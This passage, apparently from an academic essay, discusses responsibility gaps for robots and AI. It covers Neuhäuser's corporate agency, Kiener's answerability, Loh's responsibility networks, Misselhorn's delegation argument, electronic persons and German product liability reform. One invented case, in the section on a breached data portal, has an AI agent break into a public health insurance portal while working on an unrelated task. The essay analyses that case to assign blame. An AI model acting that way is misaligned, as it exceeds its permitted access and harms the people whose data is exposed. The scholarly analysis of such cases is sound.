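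This is hard to reconcile with his abstract, where he sees no reason at present to regard robots as responsible agents and wants to include them in groups without conceiving of them as moral agents. Neuhäuser probably meant that the group is responsible and the robot merely belongs to it. He treats companies this way, without dividing their responsibility among their members, and it would be odd to make an exception for robots. Still, the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone could hold that a machine bears a little responsibility without being a moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä mention that the philosopher F. Allan Hanson holds something like this view. They may also have had a particular passage of Neuhäuser's chapter in mind.

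Hakli and Mäkelä's own objection is that robots cannot be partly responsible if they cannot be moral agents. They argue that robots cannot be moral agents, using Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, on which an agent's history matters as well as its abilities. In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers secretly give an easy-going philosopher the values of a workaholic colleague. Afterwards the two may think alike, but only the colleague is autonomous in living by those values. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in a similar position to the philosopher because engineers made it what it is. On their view, even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Their argument therefore covers future robots too, whereas Neuhäuser leaves open that one might qualify as a moral agent.

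One difficulty with the argument is that people also design companies. Founders write a company's purposes into its statutes before it has done anything, so if a designed origin excludes robots, it is unclear why it would not exclude companies too. A defender of corporate agency could answer that a company's members can later reject those purposes from within. But that makes the ability to revise one's values the criterion, and a robot might one day acquire that ability too.

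The conditional objection is sound against anyone who gives the robot a share of the responsibility, but not against the view that only the group is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that hybrid collectives cannot be morally responsible at all, which would be a more serious problem for that view if correct. Much depends on what the machines do in the group. A delivery firm that was a moral agent before it bought a robot is still one afterwards, because its human members still do the deliberating. If AI systems wrote the firm's strategy and answered its critics, and the humans only signed, it would be much less clear where the firm's moral standpoint came from.

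### A breached data portal

A second invented case involves more parties than the delivery robot case. In it, a technology company develops an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers without a person approving each step. While working on another task, the agent breaks into the data portal of a public health insurance scheme, and the government learns of this only three months later. The analysis below applies Neuhäuser's ideas to the case and does not report his views.

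The AI agent caused the breach, but on his account it does not deserve blame. The company that developed it is a better candidate for blame. It has strategies, rules and employees who can deliberate about them, so it is a moral agent in the sense of the 2011 book. Whether it deserves blame depends on what it controlled and what it knew. The company presumably had considerable control over what its agents could access. If its staff already knew that other agents had gone beyond their instructions, they could hardly call this kind of harm unforeseeable. If they discovered those cases only after the breach, the company has a better excuse.

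The delay is a separate matter. If the company knew about the breach during those three months, people there either decided to keep quiet or failed to make a decision, so there is no responsibility gap. Individual employees may also deserve blame, for instance for ignoring a warning, and so may the portal's operators if they left a known weakness open.

Present duties fall on more parties. In Miller's terms, the company has connections through causation and ability, since it is best placed to find out what its agent did and to restrict what other agents can do. The government did not cause the breach, but it has a connection to the people whose data the portal handles, and it can inspect, legislate and demand answers. Young's model is less useful for the breach, because it can be traced to one company's agent. The model fits the wider practice of releasing agents with broad access because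 competitors do so and customers find them convenient. Rival developers and customers share some responsibility for changing that practice, though it would be silly to blame them for this breach.

Giving the AI agent a share of the blame would add nothing here, because the agent could not compensate anyone and correcting it is its developer's job.

### Too many responsible parties

An old objection to shared responsibility is that each of the many parties on the list may feel the matter is mostly someone else's problem. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts the long list and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible parties where others see a gap in responsibility.

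Kiener starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The child's parents may still demand that he answer for what happened, and he would wrong them again if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener holds that people are morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. He then imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds it up when fog seems to clear. Its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused an accident, but together they make the car skid and crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so may be testers, regulators and designers, who each had a duty to guard against such crashes.

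Kiener also explains why a person is no less answerable when others are involved. Following Michael Zimmerman, he distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because one person's wrongdoing does not excuse another's. If the health insurance portal had a weakness, its operators would be answerable too, but this would not make the AI agent's developer any less answerable.

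This answers the objection in principle, but only for a weaker kind of responsibility than the one Neuhäuser has in mind. Carol and Dan did nothing wrong, so neither deserves punishment, and the gap remains on the merit-based concept. Kiener replies that once people answer properly for the harm they cause, those who believe in the gap must explain why blame is also needed. Blame remains appropriate where the answers reveal fault. This reply is convincing for an unlucky skid, but less convincing when a large company can give polished answers after every accident and carry on as before.

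Kiener admits that there is also a practical difficulty, since it is not feasible to call everyone to account and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that suitable people could volunteer to take responsibility, which would give others permission to hold them answerable. Corporate moral agency offers another solution, which is to hold the delivery firm responsible. This choice is not arbitrary, because the firm runs the robots and has better access to information and money than any one employee. Neuhäuser insisted in 2011 that a company's responsibility overlaps with that of its members and does not replace it, so the pedestrian can go to the firm first and still blame the technician who ignored the warnings.

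This works less well in a network of several organisations. If the delivery firm blames the sensor manufacturer and the manufacturer blames the city, the pedestrian faces Kiener's dilemma again. It would help if a legislature had decided beforehand who has to answer first.

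## How German-language ethics and law took up the question

Neuhäuser's clearest influence is on Janina Loh, now Toni Loh. Loh first used the idea of a responsibility network at Wulf Loh's suggestion, in a 2017 chapter they wrote together on autonomous cars. In the second part of *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, Loh (2018) credits the term to Neuhäuser's 2014 chapter and aims to make it more precise.

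### Loh's responsibility network

Loh describes a network using the five elements of responsibility: subject, object, authority, addressee and norms. In a theft, each is easy to identify. In a network, one party can be the subject of one responsibility, the object of another and the authority in a third. A party can also fill two roles in the same responsibility. Children, for example, are both the object and the addressees of their parents' responsibility for their well-being.

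Loh then adds the rule that everyone involved bears responsibility to the degree that they have the necessary competences, which are the abilities to communicate, act and judge. This rule is Loh's own, not Neuhäuser's. It cannot settle a case alone, because a technician whose job is to watch the delivery robot has a duty that an equally competent passer-by lacks. Loh can account for this difference because different norms apply to the two. The rule is probably best understood as a limit on how much responsibility someone can bear.

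In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh (2019) describes a network as very large and combining several responsibilities. Its parties hold different positions, and its elements often overlap. It is hard to say who the subjects are or which norms apply, and it may even be unclear whether there is any definite responsibility. Loh's examples are the climate, the global financial market and road traffic.

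### Road traffic

Nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as the safety of people on the road, getting from one place to another quickly, and preparing new drivers for the moral demands of driving. The network of parties includes owners, sellers, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. The human driver belongs to it too, even while the car drives itself.

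In the example, a programmer might be responsible for software that brakes in time. Pedestrians are the addressees, a court is the authority, and safety law supplies the norms. A driving instructor might instead be responsible for teaching learners when not to trust the software. The public may be the authority when voters judge whether a government has made the roads safe enough.

Loh compares the driving system's capacity for responsibility to that of an infant or an animal. The system cannot be a subject in the network because there are always better qualified humans, but it can be an object of responsibility, for instance when an engineer answers for how it behaves. Loh's reason for ruling the system out as a subject is weaker than Neuhäuser's, because it depends on such humans being available. Neuhäuser thinks that robots fall short whether or not a human can take the blame.

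Loh thinks the car could even be an addressee of responsibility, because in Loh's account the addressee is the reason a responsibility exists and need not be able to answer for anything. The law that a thief breaks, for example, can be an addressee. If being a moral patient depends on sentience, as Neuhäuser suggests it might, engineers owe care to the passengers, but to the car only figuratively.

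Loh's reasons for ranking machines so low partly match Neuhäuser's. Loh takes four kinds of autonomy from the philosopher Stephen Darwall and thinks that machines can imitate two of them: acting on the weightiest reasons, and acting without being fully determined by outside factors. Loh thinks that, for the foreseeable future, only humans can have the other two, which are choosing their own values and reflecting on their own moral principles. Reflecting on moral principles is close to the deliberation that Neuhäuser requires of a moral agent.

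Loh's test for telling simpler machines from more advanced ones is less convincing. It depends on whether a machine's algorithms always give the same output for the same input. Loh placed driving systems in the lower class because they did not learn and their outputs were fixed. But a program that chooses at random would count as more advanced without being any more sensitive to moral values, and a system that has learned a great deal may still give fixed outputs. Driving software that has learned from data therefore doesn't clearly belong to either class.

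### Responsibility without a bearer

Some theorists assign responsibility to "the system" rather than to any person or group. Loh doubts that this helps, because the concept of responsibility is supposed to bring order to confusing situations and help people decide what to do, and in practice people always look for someone who can bear it. Loh considers "the system" an empty word that only seems to name a responsible subject.

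This doubt applies only partly to the network. No single subject is responsible for road traffic as a whole, but each of the smaller responsibilities is supposed to have a subject. This works only if the division leaves nothing out. Suppose a self-driving car misreads a road sign half covered by snow and hits a cyclist. The programmer had tested the software thoroughly, the city had maintained the sign, and the driver looked up within a second. Each of them did their part, so the cyclist still has nobody to blame. The network does show who should do what now. For example, the programmer should train the software on snowy signs. The network is therefore better at assigning forward-looking responsibility than at closing the gap in blame.

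Loh later became more critical of such approaches. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) count network responsibility among the moderate repairs that do not go far enough, and call for a "truly social-relational" concept. They argue that anyone who understands responsibility as the ability to answer is committed to all five elements and cannot drop or redefine the subject when it is hard to find. This argument works better against theories of system responsibility than against Loh's network, which keeps all five elements. But their other objection, that the traditional concept fails whenever nobody has the required properties, also applies to the network.

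Loh's 2019 survey describes a possible relational concept of responsibility, in which responsibility would arise between humans and non-humans as they interact and would not belong to any of them alone. F. Allan Hanson gives the example of two people who intend to kill someone. One chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. Hanson considers the two people and the car jointly responsible. Loh points out that Hanson still requires a human in the group, because only humans have a will, and so returns to the individualism he wanted to leave behind.

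In *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus*, Funk (2024) has a more basic worry about such theories. He criticises the philosophers Karen Barad and Rosi Braidotti for putting humans and machines on the same level. If people may not single themselves out as the makers of machines, he argues, nobody is responsible for technology any more. Loh, who draws on Barad, insists that individuals can still be responsible for what they do. But someone has to pick out those individuals, as the police would in Hanson's case by arresting the two people and impounding the car. That requires asking what the people knew and could control, which brings back the traditional concept of responsibility.

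### Misselhorn on delegating decisions

Misselhorn's *Roboterethik* (2019) parallels Neuhäuser's work but is not evidence of his influence. Its bibliography lists the 2015 volume containing his English chapter, but only as a book Misselhorn edited.

Misselhorn starts with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and must either suck it up or drive round it. Engineers have built a prototype that spares insects, with an optional "kill button" for spiders. As machines take on harder tasks, programmers can foresee fewer of the machines' choices, so people in effect delegate moral decisions to them. Misselhorn regards such machines as agents in a limited sense. They bear no responsibility, because they lack consciousness, free will and the capacity for self-reflection.

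Neuhäuser agrees with her that robots are not responsible, and his demand for deliberation resembles her point about self-reflection. But he objects to weaker kinds of moral agency, while she accepts one. His argument also does not depend on free will or on consciousness in the sense of feeling.

Misselhorn takes her account of the responsibility gap from Robert Sparrow's work on military robots. A gap arises if nobody intended the robot to break the rules of war, could foresee that it would, or could control it once it had started. Misselhorn doubts that the obvious solution, having a human supervise the machine and step in when necessary, is enough. People cannot concentrate for hours and then react within a second. They also depend on the information the system gives them, and if the system has passed many quality checks, they may have good reason to trust it more than their own doubts.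 She thinks it unfair for users to take on full responsibility at the press of a button when the programmers' algorithms largely determine what happens, so for her a gap can arise even when a human makes every decision.

A technician who has to watch twenty delivery robots has little real control over them, even with a stop button. The firm decided how many robots each technician would watch, so it is a better candidate for blame than the technician, and Neuhäuser's theory of companies explains how a firm could deserve blame.

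Misselhorn also wants to limit what people delegate to machines. She argues that machines should not decide about life and death, because even in war people are at most permitted to kill, never obliged to, so a human should decide. She extends this argument to cars that choose whom to hit when they cannot avoid a collision. Against a proposal she takes from Hilgendorf, that killing innocent people remains wrong but there is still a duty to kill as few as possible, she objects that one person would then have a duty to do what the potential victims have a right to prevent.

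She would let a machine used in elderly care weigh privacy against health according to each user's own values. This handles reasonable disagreement well when the user is the main person affected. It does not work for the delivery robot, because the pedestrian and the dog's owner may want different things and neither is its user.

The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, took a similar position in its 2023 opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and machine"). It argued that machines do not act in the full sense and cannot take over human responsibility. Its main test is whether delegating a task to a machine expands or reduces people's authorship of their own actions. The Council applies this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The test covers a danger that the debate about responsibility gaps can miss. An official who always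 signs what the software recommends is still responsible, so there is no gap, but may gradually lose the ability to judge a case.

German-language writers still use Neuhäuser's general work on responsibility. In 2025, for example, Laukötter took up the definition from his handbook article.

### Electronic persons

Lawyers can also create a new bearer of responsibility. An electronic person would be a machine with its own legal status that could hold duties or be liable. The 2012 volume that contains Neuhäuser's chapter on artificial intelligence also includes a piece by Hilgendorf asking whether robots can act culpably. In 2013, Beck discussed the advantages and disadvantages of electronic persons, and Gruber's *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* listed the electronic person as one of several options. The others were to make the manufacturer, operator or user pay,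 or to leave the loss with the victim.

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider legal personality, in the long run, for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. By 2020, the Parliament had changed its position and wrote that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Making robots themselves liable is attractive because a victim would have a single opponent to sue, much as with a company. But a robot has no money unless someone gives it some, and compulsory insurance for its operator would pay the victim just as well. If victims could claim only what the robot owned, its manufacturer might escape part of the cost.

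The volume edited by Gless and Seelmann contains criminal-law arguments on both sides. Gerhard Seher argues that a legal person must be able to understand a legal norm as a command. If Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed the distance a car must keep when overtaking, a human would have to write the new rule into the car's program. Seher limits his conclusion to machines that have not yet learned to read and to follow the television news with understanding. Those abilities seemed far off in 2016, but a language model can now read such a judgment and explain what it requires of an overtaking car. Seher could still reply that the model does not take the rule as a command addressed to itself.

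He makes a separate argument about guilt, which he understands as a judgement by the legal community. As long as people see robots as things, they will not regard a harmful malfunction as an attack on the law, so there is no need to find the robot guilty. This could change if people stopped seeing robots as things.

In the same volume, Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona set a much lower bar for personhood. They hold that having beliefs requires only assigning probabilities to states of affairs, and they think artificial intelligence is not far from meeting other common criteria, such as memory and second-order desires. They also warn that setting the bar too high could allow artificial intelligence to suffer. That is a reason to protect a machine that can feel, but not to make it liable. Neuhäuser's distinction between agency and patiency helps separate these two questions, but it appears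 in his English chapter, and there is no sign that Erhardt and Mona relied on it.

Seher would instead hold the people who make or use the machine responsible under the ordinary rules. They cannot excuse themselves by calling a particular error unforeseeable, because everyone knows that learning machines will sometimes cause harm. But if the state licenses a dangerous machine and its operator follows all the rules, the harm falls under "permitted risk". The operator then goes unpunished, and the law deliberately accepts that nobody is to blame.

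### Who has to pay

Compensation is easier to settle. Gruber compares robots to the early railways. Under the old rules, victims could claim damages only from someone who was at fault, and in many accidents nobody was, so passengers and workers bore the losses. Legislators responded with statutes such as the German liability act of 1871, which made operators pay regardless of fault. Gruber sees this as attaching liability to the joint operation of people and machines, though a legal person must still pay. Gruber's view resembles Neuhäuser's idea of responsible groups that include robots, but Gruber published it before either of Neuhäuser's chapters on robot responsibility.

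Loh sees the beginnings of a responsibility network in German civil law. Someone injured by a self-driving car can first claim compensation from the car's keeper. The keeper may then recover this from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer from the company that wrote the software. Each company can still blame the next, but the victim doesn't have to wait for them to agree.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens claims against manufacturers, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's bill is the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March 2026, and the new act is due to replace the 1989 act on the same day as the EU deadline.

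Under the bill, software and AI count as products. Heise online's *Update for liability law* explains that it will make no difference whether a faulty part or faulty code caused an accident. Non-commercial open-source software remains exempt. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* adds that it will be easier for consumers to prove their claims, and that service providers and online marketplaces can also be liable. According to *Product liability extended*, from the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), the bill will require companies to disclose relevant evidence and will remove liability caps.

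The rules on evidence may matter most for learning machines. A pedestrian can describe how a delivery robot swerved but cannot examine its software, while the manufacturer has the test results and records of earlier accidents. With that evidence, the pedestrian may be able to show that the software was defective without proving that any particular engineer was careless.

Product liability still requires a defect. If the robot was as safe as people could reasonably expect and swerved anyway, the pedestrian needs another basis for a claim. German law provides one for cars by making the keeper liable without fault. Where no such rule applies, the pedestrian would have to show that someone was negligent, for example that the firm ignored complaints about swerving robots. The new act will cover only products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, so a pedestrian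 hit by an older robot will have to rely on the earlier law.
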